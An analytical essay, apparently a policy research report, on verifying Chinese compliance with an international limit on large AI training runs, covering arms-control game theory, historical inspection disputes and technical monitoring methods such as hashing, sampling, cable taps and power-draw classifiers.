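China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, but by October 2025 it had 14 percent of the world's mining, the third-largest share of any country. Blockhead's *China reclaims position as major bitcoin mining hub despite 2021 ban* (2025), which summarises a Reuters investigation, says miners were using cheap electricity and spare data center capacity in provinces such as Xinjiang. Bitcoin mining uses roughly 20 gigawatts worldwide, so China's share would be nearly 3 gigawatts, enough to run more than two million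 H100s.

This seems to support a high value for e, even for a ban from a powerful central agency. It probably overstates the problem for a compute limit, though. Mining machines work independently, so their owners can scatter them among small sites, while the chips in a large training run need fast connections to each other.

It is also unclear whether enforcement failed or Beijing stopped trying. Unlock Blockchain reports that a miner in Xinjiang told Reuters new mining projects were under construction, and that neither the NDRC nor the regional government answered Reuters' questions. Four years after the ban, Beijing almost certainly knows about 3 gigawatts of mining. If it knows and does nothing, the breach counts as deliberate under the definition that fits a compute limit, although tolerating miners who use surplus electricity is very different from ordering a secret project. AsiaOne's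 *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) describes a similarly ambiguous case, involving restricted Nvidia chips in ventures backed by local governments.

Evidence that provinces disobey Beijing would not rule out a secret state project either. Beijing needs cooperation from thousands of companies and officials to enforce a limit, but only one site and perhaps a few hundred people to break it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts 287 contributors credited in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4. Dodge and Hochberg could therefore be right about the leadership even if *Local detours* is right about the provinces.

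The essay suggests that China's leaders could sign a treaty while planning to break it once the country no longer needed foreign chips, and describes this kind of national calculation as probably the biggest obstacle to an ambitious agreement. If China did plan this, s would rise as Huawei's output grew. Foreign governments would be losing their sales records at the same time, so the chance of catching a deliberate violation could fall as the temptation to commit one increased.

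### Looking for signs of intent

Outsiders can't observe what China's leaders decide in private, so they would have to infer from Beijing's behavior whether a breach was deliberate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring governments to report violations. A government should usually notice a breach on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one could be a sign that it was involved.

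A government's failure to report a violation is stronger evidence of intent if it has good domestic monitoring, because ignorance is a weaker excuse. If a large cluster on Beijing's own platform ran at full load for two months and Beijing said nothing, that would look much worse than silence about a warehouse that had never connected to the platform. However, a cheating government could report a few minor corporate breaches to appear honest.

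Washington could also tell Beijing about a suspicious site and see whether Beijing closed it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that honest leaders would close it within a month 90 percent of the time, and that cheating leaders would do so 40 percent of the time, sacrificing the site to save the agreement. In the strong-control case, closure would lower the chance that the violation was deliberate from 68 to 49 percent. If the site stayed open, the chance would rise to 93 percent. A refusal to close the site would therefore leave much less doubt than closure would. Either way, Beijing would learn that Washington had found the site.

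Scher proposes that leaders publicly declare secret AI projects a serious offence, even for people acting on a superior's orders. The CIA's director set a precedent in 1973 when he ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Scher doesn't consider this kind of declaration to be verification in the usual sense, but rivals would see it and it could make a secret project less likely. An official who received an illegal order could point to the leader's own words. In China, the declaration's value would depend on whether anyone could safely report an order from the top.

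The evidence of a breach may be doubtful. In the model, every discovery is real, but if searches produced a false alarm in 5 percent of cases without a violation, 38 of the 126 alarms under strong control would be false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification and a closer investigation of the suspicious site. Foreign governments could then ask for more intrusive inspections, demand a temporary shutdown of some AI clusters or impose a partial penalty.

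A shutdown would stop a violation only at the clusters inspectors could watch, so a secret site could keep running. The early steps are less disruptive, but they take time, and a very large cluster could finish the training run within a month. Beijing would also have to let inspectors see more than they normally could, which even a government with nothing to hide might refuse.

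## Why a state able to open its data centers may refuse

A government that is complying with a compute limit may still have good reason to keep inspectors out. Inspectors who can confirm that a data center is not running a forbidden job can usually see other things too, some of which would help their own government in a war or a technological race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. They argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain why such agreements are rare, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let the other side inspect.

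### A model of arming and monitoring

Their model has one state that could arm and another that monitors it, though they report similar results when both can do both. For a compute limit, let China be the state that could arm, by secretly training a model above 10^26 FLOP, and let the United States be the monitor. The two divide a set of disputed benefits again and again, and each period has four steps:

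1. The United States either starts a costly response, such as sanctions, military strikes or an arms race, or offers China a share of the benefits.
2. China opens its sites to monitoring or keeps them closed, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If China accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in arming. The investment may succeed or fail, and both sides learn of a success at once.
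4. If the investment fails, the United States may still detect the attempt, and its chances are better if the sites are open.

In a deal, China doesn't arm, and in return the United States offers it more than it would otherwise get. If the United States catches China cheating, the generous offers stop. A deal can work without any access to Chinese sites if

δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_n − V_p].

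| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Worth of a benefit next period, compared with the same benefit now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of investment in arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ_c | Chance of detecting a failed attempt while the sites are closed | 0.2 |
| k | Cost of one period of investment | 0.05 |
| S | What the two states gain in total by avoiding arming and conflict | 1 |
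| W_n | Value of a conflict to the arming state once it is newly armed | W_n − V_p = 5 |
| V_p | What the arming state gets after the other side catches and punishes it | |

The left side is what China would expect to lose by cheating. The United States can offer at most the whole gain, S, as a reward for compliance, and it can withdraw the reward only if it learns of the cheating. The right side is what China would expect to gain by cheating: the chance of success times the value of success, minus the cost.

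With these invented numbers, the right side is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.425, and the left side is 0.095 + 0.855τ_c. To deter cheating, the United States therefore has to detect at least 39 percent of failed attempts in each period. If it detects only 20 percent through satellites, trade records and spies, the left side is 0.266, so cheating is worthwhile and the two states need a deal that includes access. If success were worth ten instead of five, the United States would have to detect at least 94 percent.

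Coe and Vaynman assume that arming takes many periods, which gives the monitor several chances to catch it. This fits a small hidden site better than a large one. If a period is a month, a 10 percent chance of success per period roughly matches a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, which would need almost ten months to finish the example run. A site with 100,000 could finish between two monthly checks. Checks therefore have to be frequent as well as accurate, because with the other numbers unchanged, even certain detection would not deter cheating once the chance of success in one period passes about 21 percent.

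They also assume that a newly armed state will reveal its strength to bargain for more. A government with a powerful secret model might prefer to use it quietly, for hacking or research, while still collecting the rewards of the deal. Cheating would then be even more tempting than the formula implies.

### The price of access

Opening the sites raises the chance of detection from τ_c to a higher level, τ_o, which replaces it in the first condition. But access also gives the United States information it could use in a conflict, so a deal with access has to meet a second condition:

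1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n + (1 − λ)V_c] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Here W_o^A is the value of a conflict to the monitoring state when it can use what access revealed, and V_c is what the arming state gets without a deal, with its sites closed. The right side is the total value of all present and future benefits, which is 20 in the example. This total must be large enough to give each state at least what it could get by openly breaking the deal. The United States could break it by using its new information to attack or race, and China could break it by expelling the inspectors and then arming.

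Suppose the United States and China are dividing a total value of 20. Without a deal, they enter an arms race that leaves the United States with 13 and China with 6, and destroys the other 1. A newly armed China would get 11. The United States would accept a deal only if it got at least 13, which leaves China at most 7. Now suppose the inspectors' findings would give the United States an advantage in the race, and that China would lose whatever the United States gained. That shift also lowers V_p, because the United States could punish China while its sites were still open.

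| Shift toward the United States | Most that China can get from a deal | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 41% |
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | No deal at any level |

China could get about 6.45 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, so it would reject a deal worth 6.4 even if the inspections were perfect. The deal fails once access to the data centers is worth more than about 0.55 to the United States, which is less than 3 percent of the total at stake. Washington could promise not to use what it learns from the inspections, but the promise would be unenforceable.

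Coe and Vaynman prove that if access revealed only whether a state was arming, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

### Perfect control and still no deal

Coe and Vaynman's model treats each state as a single actor, so no provincial official hides a data center from Beijing. Even with this assumption of perfect domestic enforcement, deals still fail, because outsiders can detect too little without permission and would learn too much with it. Giving Beijing more power over its companies would not remove that obstacle.

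The way a state governs can make the second problem worse. Coe and Vaynman compare a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites to one where the government controls the press and the military runs the sites. Inspectors would learn little new in the first country, but in the second the same visit could reveal the state of the economy, corruption, or disagreements within the army. China falls between the two, because companies run most of its known data centers but its government is much more secretive than the American one.

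Refusing access is weak evidence of cheating. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, the arming state keeps its sites closed to protect its position in a future conflict, even though everybody knows it is arming.

Iraq is a clear case of a government that controlled its own territory and still could not prove its compliance. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. At the time, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether agreeing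 to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. But senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The United States had reason to be suspicious. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. The case is more extreme than anything likely in a Chinese data center, where inspectors would not learn how to reach the country's leader. But it shows that a ruler can have the power to end a programme and still be unwilling to let outsiders confirm that he has ended it.

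Britain had a reason to refuse inspections in 1932, when the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Beijing could have a similar worry, since a visit to a large data center could show how many of its chips were smuggled, how often Huawei's chips fail and how far below their top speed they run in large groups. Washington could use this information to aim its export controls at the worst shortages.

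### Data centers with several kinds of user

Whether inspectors can avoid seeing such secrets depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 military technologies by two features. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

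Agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". They place five technologies there, including cyber weapons and drones. States have reached an arms control agreement on only one of the five, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

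Satellites moved into the dead zone as they improved. Early military and civilian satellites looked and behaved differently, so American officials thought US intelligence could verify the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces and companies both depended on satellites by then. Three attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

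Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face insurmountable problems of the same kind. But their forecast is about military uses of AI, and a limit on the size of training runs avoids part of the difficulty, because an inspector would have to find out how many operations a run used but not whether its purpose was military or commercial. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when governments could not agree on limits for tanks and other military vehicles because civilian factories could make them too. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check, but civilians would have had to give up far too much. The example limit would require a smaller sacrifice, since it allows large runs that developers declare.

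The limit does not address the integration of civilian and military computing, because the same data center may serve a shopping company, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. Suppose a military user occupies one hall with 20,000 H100-equivalents at a campus like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia. If inspectors agree to skip that hall, its chips could complete a forbidden training run in about five months. If they monitor it, they learn how much computing the military uses and when its demand rises, perhaps before an exercise or a cyberattack.

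Moving military work to separate buildings would protect the secrets better, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran relied on a similar separation. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agreement provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Inspectors at the nuclear plants could track the uranium that any bomb would need. Once a military data center has its chips, inspectors would have no similar bottleneck to monitor outside the building, so exempting it from inspection would mean trusting the owner about everything it ran.

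### Daley's three warnings

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this research to AI and argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. This trade-off is the first of its three warnings. To check a declared run, inspectors might ask about the number of chips, their connections, their workload and the run itself. From the answers, they could work out how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

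Daley also warns that better monitoring can mean better spying. An analyst with good AI tools could combine harmless-looking compliance records with power use, satellite images, job advertisements and research papers to estimate when a laboratory will finish its next model. The inspected government also has to consider what future systems might extract from records it hands over today. Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that governments used to have a fairly good idea of which facts they needed to hide, but AI analysis makes them less sure.

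The third warning is that politicians, not engineers, decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but how many inspections would be enough was a political judgment. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a compute limit could likewise treat any imaginable way of hiding a run as proof that the limit could not be verified.

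These problems can reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley bases this argument on history and does not measure how strong the effect would be for AI.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections despite the risk of revealing military secrets. When they began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. In the second round, it asked for access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also came to think that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. The two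 countries signed a treaty in 1987, after the United States accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

Daley's main proposal, "filterability", generalises the idea behind that sensor. Inspectors should learn whether the rule is being kept and as little else as possible. Before an agreement took effect, technical experts would establish what else each monitoring tool could reveal. They would also test whether an analyst could learn more by repeating the same question or combining the answers with other data. The agreement would limit how long inspectors could keep records and let the inspected side check what the inspectors had collected.

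In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a good filter would keep a deal close to the top row of the table, where access does not affect the arms race. For the example limit, a laboratory might prove only that a run had stayed below 10^26 FLOP, without showing its logs. If it did this after every run, the dates would still reveal how often it trained new models. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and says it is conjecture whether such a filter could withstand a hostile state.

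The inspected government also has to be able to see for itself that the filter works, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. Human inspectors make this difficult because their hosts can choose their route and confiscate their notes but can't check what they remember. A fixed camera is better because both sides can agree on where it points and how sharp its pictures are. With a more advanced tool, the monitoring state might have to reveal secrets of its own to explain how the tool works.

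### Beijing's reasons

China has not yet had to answer a proposal to inspect its data centers, so the best evidence of how it might respond is a dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip.

On 31 July 2025, the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" (hidden ways for an outsider to gain access) in its H20 chip. Chinese regulators were concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). The CAC cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The article adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

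Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote access, and argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that nobody should add such features. But by 12 August, Chinese officials had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was strongest for work related to government or national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

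Beijing had reason to worry about tracking. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) links Nvidia's summons to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. Their bill, the Chip Security Act, was still being considered for inclusion in the annual US defense bill in November 2026. Security may also have been partly a convenient argument, since Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

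The American chip industry's association had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

The bill would also allow human inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which lists "periodic on-site audits" at the buyer's premises as one of several ways to check that nobody has diverted the chips. The US Commerce Department would choose the method. A Chinese company with licensed H200s might then have to admit auditors enforcing American law, although Chinese auditors could not inspect data centers in the United States.

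An agreed compute limit could be reciprocal, which would answer part of this objection, but China would still need to know whether it could trust the equipment. A device that only reports a chip's activity is much less threatening than one that can also switch the chip off in a crisis, and Chinese engineers would have to examine the device closely to know which kind they had. American officials would worry that a meter built into a Huawei chip might underreport the chip's activity.

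Chinese officials also appeal to sovereignty. In August 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, called on all parties to respect every country's "digital sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Lin was responding to a reported American plan to stop members of a US-led AI partnership from joining similar groups, so his remark is weak evidence of China's position on inspections. Some Chinese specialists do not treat verification as a foreign imposition. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

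### American secrets

The United States has repeatedly asked for inspections it would not have accepted itself. American officials eventually concluded that their own proposal to inspect missile sites at any time and place was too dangerous, because Soviet inspectors could have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting satellites for hidden weapons could create an "unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

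American law leaves room for a similar refusal today. The United States belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections at short notice, but a 1998 law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. A president would probably want the same power over data center inspections. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies keep their most secret government work in separate data centers, which makes their commercial sites safer to inspect. But if the agreement exempted the secret sites, China could not know what ran there.

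AI laboratories would have their own reasons to object. The details an inspector needs to calculate the size of a training run, such as the number of chips and the share of their top speed they achieve, also reveal how good a company's engineering is. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing files about the company's AI data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. The laboratories would not want to give a Chinese inspector a legal way to learn similar information. Because they run the largest training runs, they would also face the most inspections and have the most to lose from a leak.

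American leaders may also doubt that a deal is worth having. Daley assumes that both countries want early warning of each other's large runs because neither expects a small lead to last. If American leaders thought being first would give them a lasting, decisive advantage, they would have little reason to give China any warning.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when governments can't safely inspect a technology, they should try to agree on how to behave with it. The United States and China have so far done something like this. Besides the AI incident channel, they agreed in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither step lets foreigners into a data center. But such agreements let a government respond to a violation only after the harm is done, and they are a poor substitute for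 a limit on training runs, because a secret run may have no effect outsiders can observe until somebody uses the model.

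## How inspections, shared records and monitoring devices could work

To check whether China is keeping to a limit on training runs, foreign governments need evidence from inside its data centers, and Beijing has to let them collect it. Most proposals follow roughly the same sequence. China would declare its sites and chips, lock its records so that nobody can change them later, let inspectors check a sample, accept monitoring of what the chips do, and open suspicious undeclared buildings to inspectors.

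| Step | What still rests on Beijing's word | What Beijing's control makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Declare sites and chips | That the list is complete | Operators already report to national registers |
| Fix the records | That the records were true to begin with | One order can give every operator the same method |
| Check a sample | Whatever inspectors did not check | Any company can be told to admit inspectors |
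| Monitor use | That nothing enters or leaves a site unmonitored | Operators can install the same devices everywhere |
| Inspect suspicious buildings | That nobody altered the site before inspectors arrived | Provincial officials have little power to block a visit |

Koopmanschap and Barten admit that they assume governments carry out the necessary measures successfully, and that they do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. In China's case, the government that runs the monitoring system may also want to hide its results.

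*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, assumes that a government and all its companies are working together to deceive inspectors. Under this assumption, Beijing's power over its companies makes their records harder to trust, and a monitoring method is useful only if it works even when every Chinese record-keeper is lying.

### Declaring sites and chips

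A declaration would list each site, its power supply, and the number and type of its chips. Beijing could probably produce one faster than Washington because it took a census in 2025 and is now building a national ledger.

The two governments would have to agree on the smallest site they must declare. MIIT's 2024 register started at about 200 H100s' worth of power, which is low enough for the example limit of 10^26 FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), written for a coalition led by the United States and China, would need a lower threshold because it would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

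Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this could start immediately if governments granted access. Chips could instead report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. A chip in Gansu cannot reply to a server in Beijing faster than the signal can travel, so the delay gives a maximum distance between them. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send valid replies from somewhere else. For a Huawei chip, the US government would have to trust a key installed by a Chinese company.

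Neither method shows that the list is complete. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short United Nations scientific brief, notes that developers' self-reports do not replace outside verification, and the same is true of governments' self-reports. Without foreign sales records for Huawei's chips, inspectors would need to count production at the factory. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

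### Fixing the records

China could use hashes to prove that it had not changed its records since making its declaration, without showing them to anyone. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. Adding a long random number to each record stops outsiders from guessing its contents and checking their guesses against the hash.

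Beijing may well classify its full national ledger, but it could hash every entry and give Washington only the hashes. If Washington later asked about a building in Inner Mongolia, Beijing could reveal the entry for that building, and Washington could confirm that it had been in the ledger from the start. Beijing could not add a missing entry later. This method would require no new hardware and would work equally well for Nvidia and Huawei chips.

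A hash shows that a record has not changed, but the record may have been false when the operator wrote it. An operator that leaves 5,000 chips out of its return can hash the false return as easily as a true one. Hashing still makes a large deception harder to maintain, because a government that has handed over the hashes cannot later edit its records to fit new evidence. It has to make the false records agree with each other before it knows what inspectors will ask.

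Some Chinese researchers favour records of this kind. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that AI systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that others besides the developers can hold them. Dong is discussing the safety of AI models, not a treaty with the United States, but the same techniques would work for both.

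### Checking a sample

Inspectors do not have to visit every site to have a good chance of finding false entries. At the end of 2025, China's national platform monitored 1,129 facilities. Suppose that operators had misreported 10 of them and inspectors chose *n* facilities at random. The chance of visiting at least one of the ten is approximately

1 − (1 − n/1,129)^10.

With 290 inspections, the chance is about 95 percent. The number of visits depends heavily on how many false entries there are.

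| Misreported facilities out of 1,129 | Random inspections for a 95 percent chance of visiting at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 32 |
| 10 | About 290 |
| 1 | 1,073 |

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a false entry. If they did so only half the time, 290 visits would give a 75 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. That is also a large number of visits, given that New START allowed each side only eighteen a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable today, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency's work as a model, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

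For the example limit, inspectors could do better by concentrating on large sites. The monitored facilities had about 1.37 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, or roughly 1,200 each on average. A site of that size would need more than six years to reach 10^26 FLOP. At most 137 of the facilities could have held 10,000 or more, so inspectors could visit all of them in fewer than half as many trips. They would have to watch for large sites that operators had declared as small, but satellite images of cooling equipment would help reveal them.

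However, inspectors cannot find an undeclared site by sampling the declaration. If Beijing left out a data center, they could visit all 1,129 listed facilities, find every entry correct and still not know about the missing one.

Sampling works even better for records of computing jobs. In a large collection, the number of records inspectors need to check depends on the share that is false, not on the size of the collection. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance of including a false one.

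A forbidden training run would affect a much larger share. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 5 percent of a month's chip time on all the AI computing capacity that China reported in March. If each record covered the same amount of chip time, 57 random checks of that month's records would have a 95 percent chance of including part of the run. Inspectors would need about 700 checks to have the same chance if they sampled from a full year's records.

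Neither side should choose the sample alone, because inspectors might use the choice to target commercial secrets and Beijing might use it to hide violations. Instead, each side can pick a secret number and send the other a hash of it. After exchanging hashes, they reveal both numbers and combine them to select the sample.

### Six ways to monitor use

Checking a record of a computing job is harder than counting chips, because the inspector has to find out what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, confirming that it met the rules, accounting for what known data centers did the rest of the time, and ruling out hidden data centers. It proposes six layers of monitoring and argues that each could eventually verify compliance on its own.

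| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Readiness | Dependence on who made the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip's own log of its work | Confirmation of which code and model ran | Some versions are already common, but a state could probably defeat them | High |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Mismatches with the declared work | Needs research and new devices | Low, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
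| Physical sensors | Power use and samples of the declared work | Whether the declared work explains what the chips did | Needs research, sensors and a trusted computing cluster | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Possible violations to investigate | Ready, but effectiveness is unclear | None |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Ready, but effectiveness is unclear | None |
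| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted communications | Possible violations, often hard to prove to others | In use, but effectiveness is unclear | None |

The paper describes the layers as largely independent, which is fair for technical failures, since a flaw in a power sensor would not affect an interview. But Beijing could block the taps, sensors and interviews with a single decision. Whistleblowers would also need protection from the state whose violation they were reporting, and China's espionage law makes that difficult to provide. Only other governments' own intelligence gathering can continue without Beijing's consent.

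Neither government trusts the other's chips, so depending on the chipmaker is a problem. Devices outside the chip partly avoid it because each side can build or examine its own.

### Accounting for chip time

Inspectors can rule out a large run without explaining every minute of computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an approach called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a violation.

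The Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, for example, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, which provide nearly 30 million chip-days a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 2.9 million. The operator would therefore have to account for more than 90 percent of the year's chip time to rule out a forbidden run of that size. If inspectors could verify only 75 percent, the rest would be enough to finish one in less than five months.

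There may be innocent reasons why some chip time is hard to explain. Chips break down, jobs crash, and customers may refuse to let inspectors see what they ran. Military users would almost certainly refuse.

A limit on the connections between chips could help in those cases. The same paper describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections can carry a finished model's answers to customers, but not the corrections that groups exchange when they train a model together. One group alone would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would have to check the cables and prevent anyone from changing them, but would not need to see the code.

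Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips might allow an intelligence agency to keep its work secret in a hall with 20,000 chips, although inspectors would still learn how many chips it had. But training methods like DiLoCo need fewer exchanges between groups, so a connection that is too slow for training today may be fast enough in a few years.

### A tap on the cables

The most detailed design published in 2026 monitors the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would work in five steps:

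1. Every cable leaving or entering the data center passes through the device.
2. The device overwrites unused parts of each message and releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot hide information in the format or the timing.
3. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the foreign inspectors.
4. The operator stores the full contents.
5. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching contents to a secure facility, which checks them against the declared work and reports only the result.

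The design does not require a processor that both governments trust. Passive glass splitters copy the light in the cables, so Chinese engineers can confirm that only hashes are going abroad, and foreign engineers can confirm that the hashes are correct. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs.

The operator could still secretly train a model inside the building. This approach aims to stop the operator from getting the model out unnoticed, which makes sense for a large model that has to reach users elsewhere. It is less useful if the operator also runs the model secretly at the same site, because a short answer to a military planner's question is much easier to hide than the model itself.

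Cankaya and colleagues also acknowledge a serious leak. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, and a cheating operator could hide data in that variation. They estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a terabyte, the size of a 500-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, in under three days. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable would shrink the leak, and they point out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released such software.

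Because the device sits on the cables, it works regardless of who made the AI chips. The later checks depend more on the type of chip. To confirm an answer from Huawei chips, the secure facility would have to repeat the calculation on identical chips or imitate them precisely in software. The design allows for chips that inspectors do not trust, as long as the inspectors control everything that goes in and out.

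Nobody has yet tested the full device in hardware. A simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, less than a two-thousandth of the speed of a typical data center cable, although engineers have built faster versions of some components for other purposes. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their proposal does not cover hidden data centers, and it assumes that guards will stop anyone from carrying a disk out of the building or laying another cable.

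Taps on the connections between chips would come closer to detecting the training itself. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved questions, including whether a split signal would need amplification and whether manufacturers could produce enough taps. It recommends starting with a demonstration on a system that only runs finished models.

### A data center that both sides trust

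The contents of the sampled records have to be checked somewhere, and neither government would want to send its own to the other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mutually verified data center, which would run calculations on secret data without revealing the data. Both governments would check its hardware and software. Simple verification devices in other data centers would supply the evidence.

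For a declared training run, the inputs might be the code, part of the training data and saved copies of the model from different stages. The center could rerun a few stages of training and check that each one produced the next saved copy from the previous one. It could then report only that the run matched its declaration and stayed within the declared number of operations.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They conclude this despite assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work. Whether governments will make the effort is a political question. By the time they could verify the rules, better algorithms could also have made 10^26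 FLOP a much less useful threshold.

The center would also need chips that both sides trusted. *A system overview* argues that neither side should ever trust a processor made by the other, even after inspecting it. It proposes having separate machines from different suppliers repeat the same calculation and comparing the results.

Under that draft, the records would also stay inside the monitored data center, which would fit Chinese law better than sending them abroad. The operator would bring the sampled data into an isolated checking room on the premises, and inspectors would receive only an answer in an agreed format. Beijing would still have to approve the arrangement, but not the export of any training logs. The draft's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent.

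### Tests in 2026

Researchers have started to test parts of these systems, mostly on very small scales. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of the electric current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Using only the current, a classifier distinguished between training, use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

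The experiments also included several ways to disguise training. One was much harder to detect than the others, but adding another test raised detection to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent, so a forbidden run that normally takes a month would take between six weeks and more than three months, giving inspectors more time to find it.

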